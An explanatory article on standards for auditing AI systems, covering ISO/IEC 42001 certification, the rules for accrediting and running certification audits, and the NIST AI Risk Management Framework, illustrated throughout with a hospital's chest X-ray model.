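# Standards and frameworks for auditing AI systems: ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, technical testing and formal assurance

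## What an audit of an AI system is, and who carries it out

An audit of an AI system is a systematic, documented examination of evidence against stated criteria. The evidence may concern the system itself, such as how often a model that reads X-rays misses a tumour, or the organisation behind it, such as who has the authority to switch the model off. Companies audit their own AI, customers audit their suppliers, and certification firms, regulators, academics and journalists carry out their own kinds of audit. The criteria range from the clauses of an international standard to a claim in a sales brochure.

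Two documents supply many of those criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and ISO (2023) calls it the world's first standard for an AI management system. An AI management system (AIMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can seek a certificate that its AIMS meets the standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI, arranged under four functions, and NIST does not certify those who follow it.

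### A test, an audit and an assurance conclusion

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a model that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer. The hospital's engineers test the model on 200 scans from patients with confirmed cancer, and it flags 184 of them, a measured rate of 92%. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO's vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. That definition does not include judging whether 92% is good or bad.

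An auditor needs a requirement to compare the figure with. If the hospital's purchasing rules require a model to catch at least 90% of cancers, the model seems to pass. But with only 200 scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the true rate may be below 90%. The auditor also has to ask whether the scans came from the hospital's own machines, whether the vendor had already trained the model on some of them, and how many healthy patients the model flagged, since a model that flags every scan catches 100% of cancers. The test alone cannot establish whether the measurement is good enough evidence that the model meets the requirement, so the auditor has to judge that.

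*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) divides an audit into steps. The auditor starts with the audit criteria and gathers objective evidence through observation, measurement, testing or other means. They then compare the evidence with the criteria to reach findings of conformity or nonconformity. Finally, they draw the audit conclusion after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit. Test results can therefore serve as audit evidence, but many audits rely on interviews and records and don't test the AI at all.

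In ISO's scheme, the criteria come before the audit so that the auditor knows which information to collect. An audit's conclusion can depend on which criteria are chosen, as a 2016 dispute shows. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that US courts used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite it as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The data supported both claims, but ProPublica and Northpointe had used different criteria for fairness. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can meet both criteria when the groups reoffend at different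 rates.

In assurance, the auditor's conclusion is also meant for people who were not present at the audit. The hospital's auditor can just write a memo for the purchasing department. If an independent firm instead signs a conclusion for the hospital's board and its insurer, people who never saw the scans will act on it, so the firm has to state clearly which criteria it used and how much evidence supports its conclusion. Accountants have formal rules for this, which distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance, which needs less evidence. ISO also uses the word more loosely, for what any statement of conformity conveys, and adds that such assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

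### Conformity assessment, and who does it

Testing and auditing are both part of conformity assessment, which ISO defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Assessors select what to examine, often a sample, and determine its characteristics by testing, inspection or audit. They then review the results and decide whether or not the object meets the requirements. If it does, they issue an attestation, which is a formal statement that it meets them. Surveillance may follow to check that the statement still holds.

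A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, and ISO allows it to be detailed or general. This matters for AI audits because a general requirement leaves more to the auditor's judgment. Two competent auditors could interpret "Manage the risk of unfair outcomes" differently, while "Catch at least 90% of confirmed cancers in this set of scans" leaves little to interpret.

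ISO classifies the people who do this work by their relation to the object. A first party provides the object, or is the object. A second party has a user's interest in it, as the hospital has in the model. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The classification depends on who controls the work, so an outside consultant who performs a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. By the same rule, a specialist firm that a developer hires and directs to attack its model in search of failures is a first party, even if the developer calls the firm "external". A first party's attestation, or formal statement, is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certification, but ISO has no term for a second party's.

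Regulators fit this scheme badly. ISO/IEC 17000 lists them as second parties, as bodies that represent users' interests, while ISO 19011 classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The confusion arises because a regulator has no commercial tie to the provider but does have a stake in the result, and this probably matters more than the classification itself.

Who carries out an audit affects who will believe its results. Verma and colleagues find that internal audits let developers improve a system before its release, but that outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them so differently and seldom publish the results. External audits address this concern, but when they take place after release, problems are corrected late and some harm may already have spread.

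### From the accreditation body to the audited organisation

A certification body audits an organisation that wants a certificate and, if satisfied, certifies it. An accreditation body, often a national one, assesses the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026, becoming the single global organisation at the top of this system.

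ISO writes standards, but it states that it certifies nobody and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. Accreditation is optional for certification bodies. ISO advises buyers to look for it, but cautions that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two companies can therefore both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when only one of their certifiers has had any outside scrutiny, and a buyer has to look up the certifiers to find out which.

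In January 2025, the AI developer Anthropic (2025) announced that its AIMS had been certified by Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. ANAB had opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, their specific requirements for AIMS certifiers, until July 2025. Before then, accreditation bodies had no published international standard on auditing an AIMS. They could apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, along with any AI rules of their own. ANAB's programme page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, now includes ISO/IEC 42006 in its criteria. In November 2025, BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced that it was the first certification body to gain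 accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets out who may carry out audits. An auditor must have at least four years of full-time work experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. The team as a whole must cover the kinds of AI within the scope of the certificate. The certification body may not advise its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, including source code and raw data. If it cannot adequately audit the AI management system without that material, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

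According to UKAS, accreditation confirms the "competence, impartiality and consistent approach" of the certification body. It applies to the auditors, not to the client's AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body certifies the client's management system rather than the AI itself.

### Management system, AI system or claim

Almost anything can be an object of conformity assessment. ISO's examples include a product, a system, data, a design, a claim, a person and an organisation. For AI, three objects matter most, and the hospital could ask for an audit of any of them.

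An audit of an X-ray model might start with the vendor's management system, checking whether someone is responsible for the model's risks and whether the vendor records radiologists' complaints and acts on them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers questions like these, but ISO requires it to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the vendor may not put it on the model. A mark on the model would need a separate product certification scheme, which can use the management system certificate to avoid repeating work.

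The hospital could instead have the model audited for use in its own setting, with its own scanners, patients and 90% rule. The auditor would then want to see test results and know where the test data came from, and would have little interest in the vendor's committee structure.

The remaining object of an audit is a claim about the system or the organisation. A vendor may state that it tests every release for bias, or that its model "detected 94% of cancers in a trial at three hospitals". An auditor of the second claim checks whether the trial took place as described and whether its records support the figure. ISO calls this verification, which means confirming that a claim about past events or results is truthful. It uses validation for checking whether a claim about a future use is plausible. Engineers who build AI use verification to mean checking that a system meets its specification,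 and validation to mean checking that it suits its intended use. Discussions of AI testing usually follow the engineers' definitions.

None of these audits can replace another. The vendor may deserve its certificate and still sell a model that does poorly on the hospital's older scanners. The 94% figure may be accurate for the three trial hospitals but not for this one, because their patients were different. A badly organised firm may produce a model that passes every test today and then ruin it with the next update.

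That last possibility is why auditors care about the life cycle of an AI system, which begins when someone decides what the system is for. Developers then collect and prepare data, design and train a model, and verify and validate the result before they deploy it. Operation and monitoring follow, and eventually retirement. A system often returns to an earlier stage. For example, if a hospital changes its scanners and the model's accuracy slips, the vendor may retrain it on new data, which makes the old test results out of date. An auditor who arrives late also depends on records from years before. Verma and colleagues use the word "auditability" for the conditions that make independent evaluation possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They report that developers often treat documenting data as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

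### Four views of what an audit should rest on

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what an AI audit should emphasise. Some favour a certified management system, because an organisation outlasts any single model and can be held to its procedures. Others favour voluntary risk management in the style of the AI RMF, which an organisation can fit to its own circumstances without an outside examiner. Many engineers would rather test the system itself than review policy documents, because the system is what makes errors such as misreading an X-ray. In the assurance profession's view, neither procedures nor test results are enough until an independent party has drawn a reasoned conclusion from them that others can rely on.

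They disagree on four questions. The first is whether a well-run management system produces safer AI systems, as the case for certification assumes, or mainly produces better records. The second is how much testing can establish about a system that will receive inputs nobody thought to test. The third is whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them, and whether they reach the same verdict on the same evidence, which ISO treats as one purpose of auditing principles. The fourth is what legal weight a certificate or framework should carry, and whether holding a certificate or following a framework should give a company any protection when its AI does harm.

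## The case for certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, and in that time the vendor of a chest X-ray model may retrain it a dozen times. A certificate based on test results would go out of date with each retraining. Defenders of certification therefore want the auditor to examine the people, rules and records that the vendor relies on to find and fix the model's faults, because these stay in place between releases.

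ISO/IEC 42001 follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act method, in which an organisation sets its aims, carries them out, checks the results and corrects the problems it finds. ISO presents this as a practical way to manage AI risks across a whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, draws the same contrast on behalf of the Standards Council of Canada, an accreditation body. Sartoretto describes the standard as requiring policy, roles and risk controls rather than the assessment of a single tool.

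Certifying the organisation also suits AI systems that keep learning while in use, as some do. Their behaviour can change without a new release, which the standard's introduction gives as a reason for managing them with special care. One audit can cover every AI system a company has, and the standard applies to both the vendor that builds the AI and the hospital that only uses it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both a bank's fraud detector and a hospital's X-ray model, so it contains no accuracy threshold and no list of compulsory tests. The organisation chooses its own, and the auditor checks that it keeps to them. The value of a certificate depends on how strongly the clauses push the organisation towards good choices.

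### What Clauses 4 to 10 require

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is identical to the international text. Its requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which use the same numbers and titles as ISO's other management system standards. A company that already runs an information-security management system can therefore extend it instead of building a new one.

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to consider what its AI systems are for, work out its own role (it may produce, provide or use AI, or do several of these), and decide which outside parties' requirements it will address. It then draws the boundary of the AIMS. This boundary matters because the "organisation" in the standard can be one division of a larger company. Under Clause 5, top management must adopt an AI policy and give someone the authority to keep the AIMS in line with the standard and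 to report on its performance.

Clause 6 covers risk assessment. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks to its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and assigns each a level. It compares these levels with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Suppose the vendor's engineers suspect that the X-ray model misses more cancers on images from old scanners. They would assess the consequences of a missed cancer for the patient and the company, estimate how often it would happen, and check whether the risk is acceptable under the vendor's criteria. The standard requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, but it prescribes no scale and lets the vendor decide which risks are acceptable.

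The vendor then plans how to treat the risks. For the old scanners, it might restrict the model to newer machines, collect more training images from old ones, or tell hospitals that a radiologist must read every scan the model clears. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. Clause 8 then requires the vendor to carry out the plan, verify that it worked and revise it if it didn't.

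Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the organisation determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the setting in which people will use it. This guards against ranking risks only by their consequences for the company, which could overlook harm to people who will never be its customers. For example, a hospital short of radiologists might accept the model's "clear" verdict without anyone looking at the scan. The vendor didn't intend this use but could foresee it, so the assessment should include it. Under the guidance in Annex B, assessors should also consider groups that need particular protection, such as children and elderly people.

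Clause 6.1.4 requires the vendor to document the impact assessment and take its results into account in the risk assessment. It lets the vendor decide whether to disclose the document, and it doesn't set a level of harm above which the vendor must not deploy.

Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. Clause 8 deals most directly with changing models, because it requires the organisation to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed. Retraining on data from a new group of hospitals would probably count as significant. A minor update might not, and the organisation again makes the first judgment. The organisation must also control the products and services it buys if they matter to the AIMS, which for many companies now include a language model they did not build and cannot inspect.

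### Monitoring, internal audit and correction

Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results. The methods must ensure valid results, and the organisation must keep evidence of those results. The clause specifies no metric, so the vendor could track the share of confirmed cancers that the model flagged each month, or only the share of staff who had completed AI training. However, a note in the standard defines "performance" to include the results of AI systems as well as those of the management system, and an auditor could cite it against a vendor that measured only the latter.

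Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the AIMS meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether staff follow and maintain it. The organisation sets up an audit programme that specifies how often audits take place, which methods they use, who is responsible for them, and how auditors plan and report them. The programme has to reflect the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits, so the vendor might audit its release process every six months and its staff training once a year.

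Each internal audit needs its own objectives, criteria and scope. For the release process, the criterion might be the vendor's own rule that no version ships until it has caught 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set, and the scope might be every release since January. The auditor picks some releases and looks for the test records. The organisation must choose auditors and run the audit so that both are objective and impartial, which rules out the engineer who ran the tests. A small firm with nobody else suitable can hire an outsider. The organisation reports the results to the relevant managers and keeps evidence that it carried out the audit programme. Clause 9.2 sets no minimum audit frequency or auditor qualifications, and it does not require anyone to rerun a test.

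Top management then reviews the AIMS under Clause 9.3. It looks at trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results, at changes inside and outside the organisation, and at what came of earlier decisions. It must record its decisions.

Clause 10 sets out what an organisation must do when something goes wrong. Suppose the internal auditor finds that a version went to three hospitals without a test record. The vendor has to correct the fault, perhaps by testing that version at once, and deal with the consequences, which could mean warning the hospitals. It then has to find the cause. If the release software let an engineer skip the test step, other products may also have been released untested, so the vendor has to look for those. After changing the software, it has to check that the change worked.

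Defenders of certification base their case on this sequence. Clause 10 requires a company to keep evidence of each nonconformity, the response and the outcome, so an outside auditor who reads three years of these records can see whether the company finds its own mistakes. An empty file is ambiguous, because the company may have made no mistakes or may never have looked for them.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

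The standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. Each group has one control objective except the life-cycle group, which has two, so there are ten objectives, although people often count nine.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
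| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing and people behind a system |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | The process and records for assessing effects on people and societies |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development objectives and processes, requirements, design, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs |
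| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User documentation, reports of harm, incidents, reporting duties |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, and keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Dividing responsibility, suppliers, customers |

An organisation starts from its risks, decides which controls it needs to treat them, and then checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. It doesn't have to adopt every control in the annex, and it can add its own. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. A hospital that buys all its AI, for example, might exclude the control on documenting system design because it doesn't design the systems itself. Acceptable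 reasons for excluding a control include that the risk assessment does not call for it and that no external rule requires it.

Two companies can hold the same certificate while operating different sets of controls. The auditor can challenge the exclusion of a control if the risk assessment doesn't support it, but if the assessment understates a risk, the Statement of Applicability will probably contain the same error.

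The wording of the controls partly supports the suspicion that the standard mainly produces records. Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to "document" something. Only a few apply directly to the system or its use. A.7.4 requires the organisation to ensure that the data used to develop and operate the system meet quality requirements it has set, and A.9.4 requires it to keep the system's use within its intended purpose.

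### What A.6.2.4 asks for on verification and validation

The control most directly about testing, A.6.2.4, is a single sentence. It requires the organisation to decide how it will verify and validate the AI system, document those measures and state the criteria for using them. Read literally, the sentence is about documentation and does not mention running or passing a test.

Other provisions close much of that gap. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement the controls it has selected and monitor whether they work. Control A.6.2.5 requires it to make sure a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. A vendor that wrote a test plan and then ignored it should therefore receive a nonconformity. The literal reading still matters when an auditor has to decide which requirement the vendor has broken.

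Annex B gives guidance on what the measures might contain, using "should" and "can" where Annex A uses "shall". The organisation has to consider this guidance but doesn't have to justify departing from it. For the X-ray vendor, the measures could include testing methods and tools, a selection of test scans that represents the hospitals where the model will be used, and criteria for release. The evaluation plan could set acceptable error rates and the range of image quality they apply to, and describe how the vendor will check that radiologists interpret the model's output correctly. If poor image resolution might excuse a weak result, the vendor should document that in advance, along with what it will do about it.

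According to the same guidance, the vendor should evaluate the system against its documented criteria. If the system falls short, the vendor should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, for example by revisiting the intended use or the performance requirements, but the guidance does not forbid releasing the system.

The organisation still chooses the metric, the threshold, the size and origin of the test set, the tester and the timing. The hospital described earlier requires a model to catch at least 90% of cancers, but its vendor could set a release criterion of 80%, meet it every time and hold a valid certificate. An auditor may ask whether 80% fits the vendor's own risk criteria and impact assessment. If the documents give a coherent reason, the auditor has no minimum figure in the standard on which to reject it, and the certificate will not show the hospital that the criterion was 80%.

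### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 set the rules for a certification audit. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) sets out the provisions of both, clause by clause, in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers seeking its accreditation.

A company applies by describing itself, the scope of certification it wants, the processes it outsources and any consultant who helped build its AI management system (AIMS). The certification body reviews the application to decide whether the body is competent to do the work, and gives reasons if it declines.

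Scope needs the closest attention at this stage. The company proposes the scope, but the certification body has to ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system and that the Statement of Applicability reflects it. On a fair reading, a vendor could not certify its model's development and leave out the team that handles complaints from hospitals. If part of the work happens outside the scope, for example on another company's servers, the risk assessment has to address the connection between the two.

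The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study the design of the AIMS, including the risk assessment and the AI policy, to judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They report the results in writing and warn the company about anything that might become a nonconformity in stage 2. The certification body reviews the report before stage 2, which it can postpone or cancel.

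In Stage 2, the auditors must evaluate whether the AIMS works in practice and confirm that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview people, watch work in progress and read records. They see only a sample, and must tell the client so in both the closing meeting and the audit report. The rules allow other methods, so an auditor could ask the vendor to run the model on a set of scans, but no rule requires this.

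When auditors find a nonconformity, they record which requirement the company has not met and their evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the remedy, since they would then be auditing their own advice at the next visit, and they must not soften the finding by listing it as an "opportunity for improvement". Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can amount to a major one, because together they may reveal a systemic failure. If the auditors sampled ten of the vendor's releases and one had no test record, they would probably grade the lapse as minor. If seven had none, they would probably grade it as major, because the release control would hardly be working.

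Before a company can be certified, the certification body needs only to accept the company's plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but it must verify that the correction of a major one has worked. If it can't do so within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must carry out stage 2 again before recommending a certificate. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify.

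The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes, and action on earlier nonconformities. For an AIMS, the report also gives the current version of the Statement of Applicability. If all is well, the audit team leader's positive conclusion is enough to maintain the certificate, without a separate decision by someone else.

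Between visits, the company has to report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The rule's examples include new owners, new key managers and major changes to the system's processes, but not a new version of a model. This fits the argument for certifying organisations, under which the AIMS should handle a retrained model by itself. It also means a vendor could replace its model entirely and the certifier might learn of it only months later.

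Outsiders can shorten that delay. If a hospital complains to the certifier, the certifier examines whether the vendor's AIMS is effective and may follow up at short notice or unannounced. It has to suspend a certificate when a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses audits at the required frequency. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the company hasn't resolved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

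In the third year, the certifier audits the whole AIMS for recertification, repeating stage 1 only if much has changed. Before the old certificate expires, the company must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The rules for certifiers must ensure that audit teams understand machine learning as well as record-keeping. Besides the work experience required under ISO/IEC 42006, ISO requires each auditor to have education equivalent to university level, at least 24 hours of training that included AIMS audits, and recent supervised practice in auditing management systems. Every auditor must know the basic concepts of AI and its life cycle. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and the client's industry, and must be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the AIMS that failed.

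Few people had audited an AIMS when the standard appeared, so ISO allowed for a transition. A team leader normally needs experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits of information-security systems can count instead. Some people who lead AIMS audits today may therefore have learned the job by auditing information security, though they too need a year of work related to AI.

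ISO/IEC 17021-1 already contains many rules on impartiality. A certification body has to analyse its conflicts of interest, including financial ones, and consult interested parties such as its clients' customers or consumer organisations. It may not let anyone claim that certification will be easier or cheaper through a particular consultancy. Someone who has advised a client on its management system normally has to wait two years before taking part in that client's audit.

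ISO/IEC 42006 goes further in places. In addition to the ban on consulting, it forbids certifiers to recommend specific solutions for an AI system or to outsource AIMS audits to another organisation, although they may still contract individual auditors. Certifiers must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover, to cover damage that follows from a breach of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO states that this isn't product liability cover. Under these rules, the client still pays the certifier.

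As a further safeguard, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to calculate audit time by a common method. Otherwise, a certifier could win clients by offering a shorter audit. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, includes a table of auditor days that the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The calculation starts from the number of people, in full-time equivalents, whose work affects the AIMS.

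Suppose the X-ray vendor employs 120 people. Of these, 44 work full time on building, testing and monitoring the model, and 12 in IT, security and legal support give it half their time, which adds 6. Four half-time contractors add another 2. The total is 52 full-time equivalents, in the band from 46 to 65. For that band, Sensiba gives 10 auditor days for a company that produces AI, 7 for one that only uses it, and 13 for one with several roles. If all 120 employees worked on the model, the figure for a producer would be 12 days, only two more for over twice as many people.

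Two auditors could use ten auditor-days in one working week. The certifier may divide the time among the team but may not reduce the total, and it must leave time for writing the report. In that week the auditors have to cover seven clauses and whichever of the 38 controls the vendor has selected. They can read how the vendor tested its model and check some records closely, but they would have little time to test the model themselves, even if they had the scans.

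The certificate must state the client, its locations, the standard, the dates and the scope, without being misleading or ambiguous. For an AI management system, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability on which it is based. A buyer can then ask for the right document but may not be allowed to see it, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to make its list of controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

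### How many certificates exist, and what they cover

No complete official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates appears to exist. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, and Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives the survey's totals for 16 standards. These include ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, which had 96,709 valid certificates, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

Buyers can look up accredited certificates one at a time in a register called IAF CertSearch. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reports that certifiers had uploaded more than 2.5 million certificates across all standards. The register has gaps, however. An IAF rule tells certification bodies to use it, but *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, from Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, explains that DAkkS does not enforce the rule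 and warns that publishing the data there voluntarily may be inadmissible. The register also excludes certificates from unaccredited bodies. Any total that a vendor or consultant quotes for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore deserves some suspicion.

The number of accredited certifiers is easier to establish, and it's still small in several countries. Japan's accreditation body for information-security and AI management systems opened its programme on 8 July 2025, the day after ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, and accredited its first two certifiers in January 2026 (ISMS-AC, 2026). The joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026). Some of the larger firms hold several accreditations. In March 2026, BSI added one from ANAB in the United States to those it already had from the British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

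A buyer needs to know a certificate's scope, because it may cover only some of a company's AI services. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, Amazon Transcribe and Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models from several developers. Customers of Amazon's other AI services could not have relied on it at that date. If a company's announcement is vague, the buyer can ask the certification body, which under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, except in rare cases such as a security concern.

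Companies can also extend the scope of a certificate. IAS, which checks whether online advertisements reach real people in suitable places, first obtained a certificate and later extended it to the AI in two more products, one that measures attention and one that detects advertising fraud. In its announcement, carried by MarTech Series, IAS names Schellman as the auditor and presents the certificate as showing customers that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". Schellman could not have certified all of that under ISO/IEC 42001, because an AIMS audit does not measure how many fraudulent advertisements the fraud detector misses.

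## The case for voluntary risk management: the NIST framework

An organisation can also manage the risks of its AI without applying for a certificate. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists 72 outcomes to aim for, from keeping an inventory of AI systems to testing them for bias. Congress directed NIST in a 2020 law to write the framework. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

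The AI RMF requires no audit and offers no certificate. A company may follow all, some or none of it, and NIST won't check. The case for keeping it voluntary rests on the framework's claims that the seriousness of a risk depends on context and that the measurement of AI risks is still immature.

### Why NIST sets no pass mark

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Both depend on how people use the system. An X-ray model that misses 8% of cancers adds little risk if two radiologists read every scan, but a great deal if nobody looks at the scans it clears. The developer often doesn't know how a customer will use the model. NIST therefore does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. A law or an industry rule may set one. If neither does, the organisation should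 define a reasonable tolerance for itself.

In 2023, NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods. Metrics can be too simple, companies can game them, and a laboratory result may not hold in a hospital. A system that replaces human work also needs a human baseline. The hospital would have to know what share of cancers its own radiologists miss on similar scans before it could call the model's 8% an improvement.

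If both claims are right, a fixed checklist looks like a poor tool. A rule that every diagnostic model must catch 90% of cases would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and vendors would tune their models to the required test. A small firm given dozens of irrelevant items might fill in the forms without changing its product, or ignore the checklist if it were voluntary. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste resources, and says the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

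The argument from context is the stronger of the two. Immature measurement is a good reason to distrust any single number, but it is also a reason to involve an outsider. If metrics are easy to game, a company that chooses both its metric and its threshold has the best opportunity to game them. NIST concedes that using the AI RMF will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives, and in 2023 it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

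The one limit NIST sets is that development and deployment should stop safely when severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or a risk is catastrophic, until the organisation can manage the risk. The organisation still judges whether any of these conditions applies.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and treats the first, *valid and reliable*, as the base for the rest. A valid system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and a reliable one keeps performing as required for a given time under given conditions. A *safe* system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A *secure and resilient* system withstands attacks, such as images altered to fool the model or tampering with its training data, and recovers from unexpected events.

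An *accountable and transparent* system is one that the people who deal with it can find out about, including its outputs, and whose results someone answers for. NIST relates this characteristic to all the others because outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. An *explainable and interpretable* system lets people understand how it reached an output and what the output means to the person using it. A *privacy-enhanced* system protects people's control over information about themselves.

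The last characteristic is *fair, with harmful bias managed*. NIST distinguishes bias in institutions and society, in data and algorithms, and in human thinking, and notes that each can occur without prejudice. For example, a radiologist who too readily trusts the word "clear" on a screen shows bias in human thinking.

These characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect patients' privacy may reduce accuracy, especially when data are scarce. Analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but in NIST's view it cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. NIST also holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a vendor shouldn't use a high accuracy score to offset a security flaw. People still have to choose the metric and threshold for each characteristic.

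### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the AI RMF has four functions. Each function contains categories, which are broad outcomes, and each category contains subcategories, which are narrower ones. For example, the outcome in MEASURE 2 is that an organisation evaluates its systems for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its subcategories include MEASURE 2.10, on privacy, and MEASURE 2.11, on fairness.

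| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, accountability, workforce diversity, risk culture, engagement with outsiders, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Context, type of system, capabilities and costs, risks of components, effects on people |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Choice of metrics, evaluation of systems, tracking risks over time, feedback on measurement |
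| Manage | 4 | 13 | Priorities and the decision to proceed, benefits and harms, suppliers, response and recovery |

Under Govern, the X-ray vendor would make its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, train its staff and plan how to retire old models safely. NIST treats Govern as part of all the other work rather than a stage to finish first. Under Map, the vendor would write down which hospitals and patients the model is for, what happens when it is wrong, how people will oversee it and how much risk the company will tolerate. The vendor should then know enough to decide initially whether to build the model.

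Measure covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which runs from a system's design through its operation. Under Manage, the vendor would rank the risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for someone responsible for doing so.

Once an organisation has some governance in place, it can carry out the functions in any order. Most users would begin with Map and go on to Measure or Manage, then repeat the process as things change. If the vendor receives a complaint about scans from old machines, for instance, it should revisit its description of where the model works.

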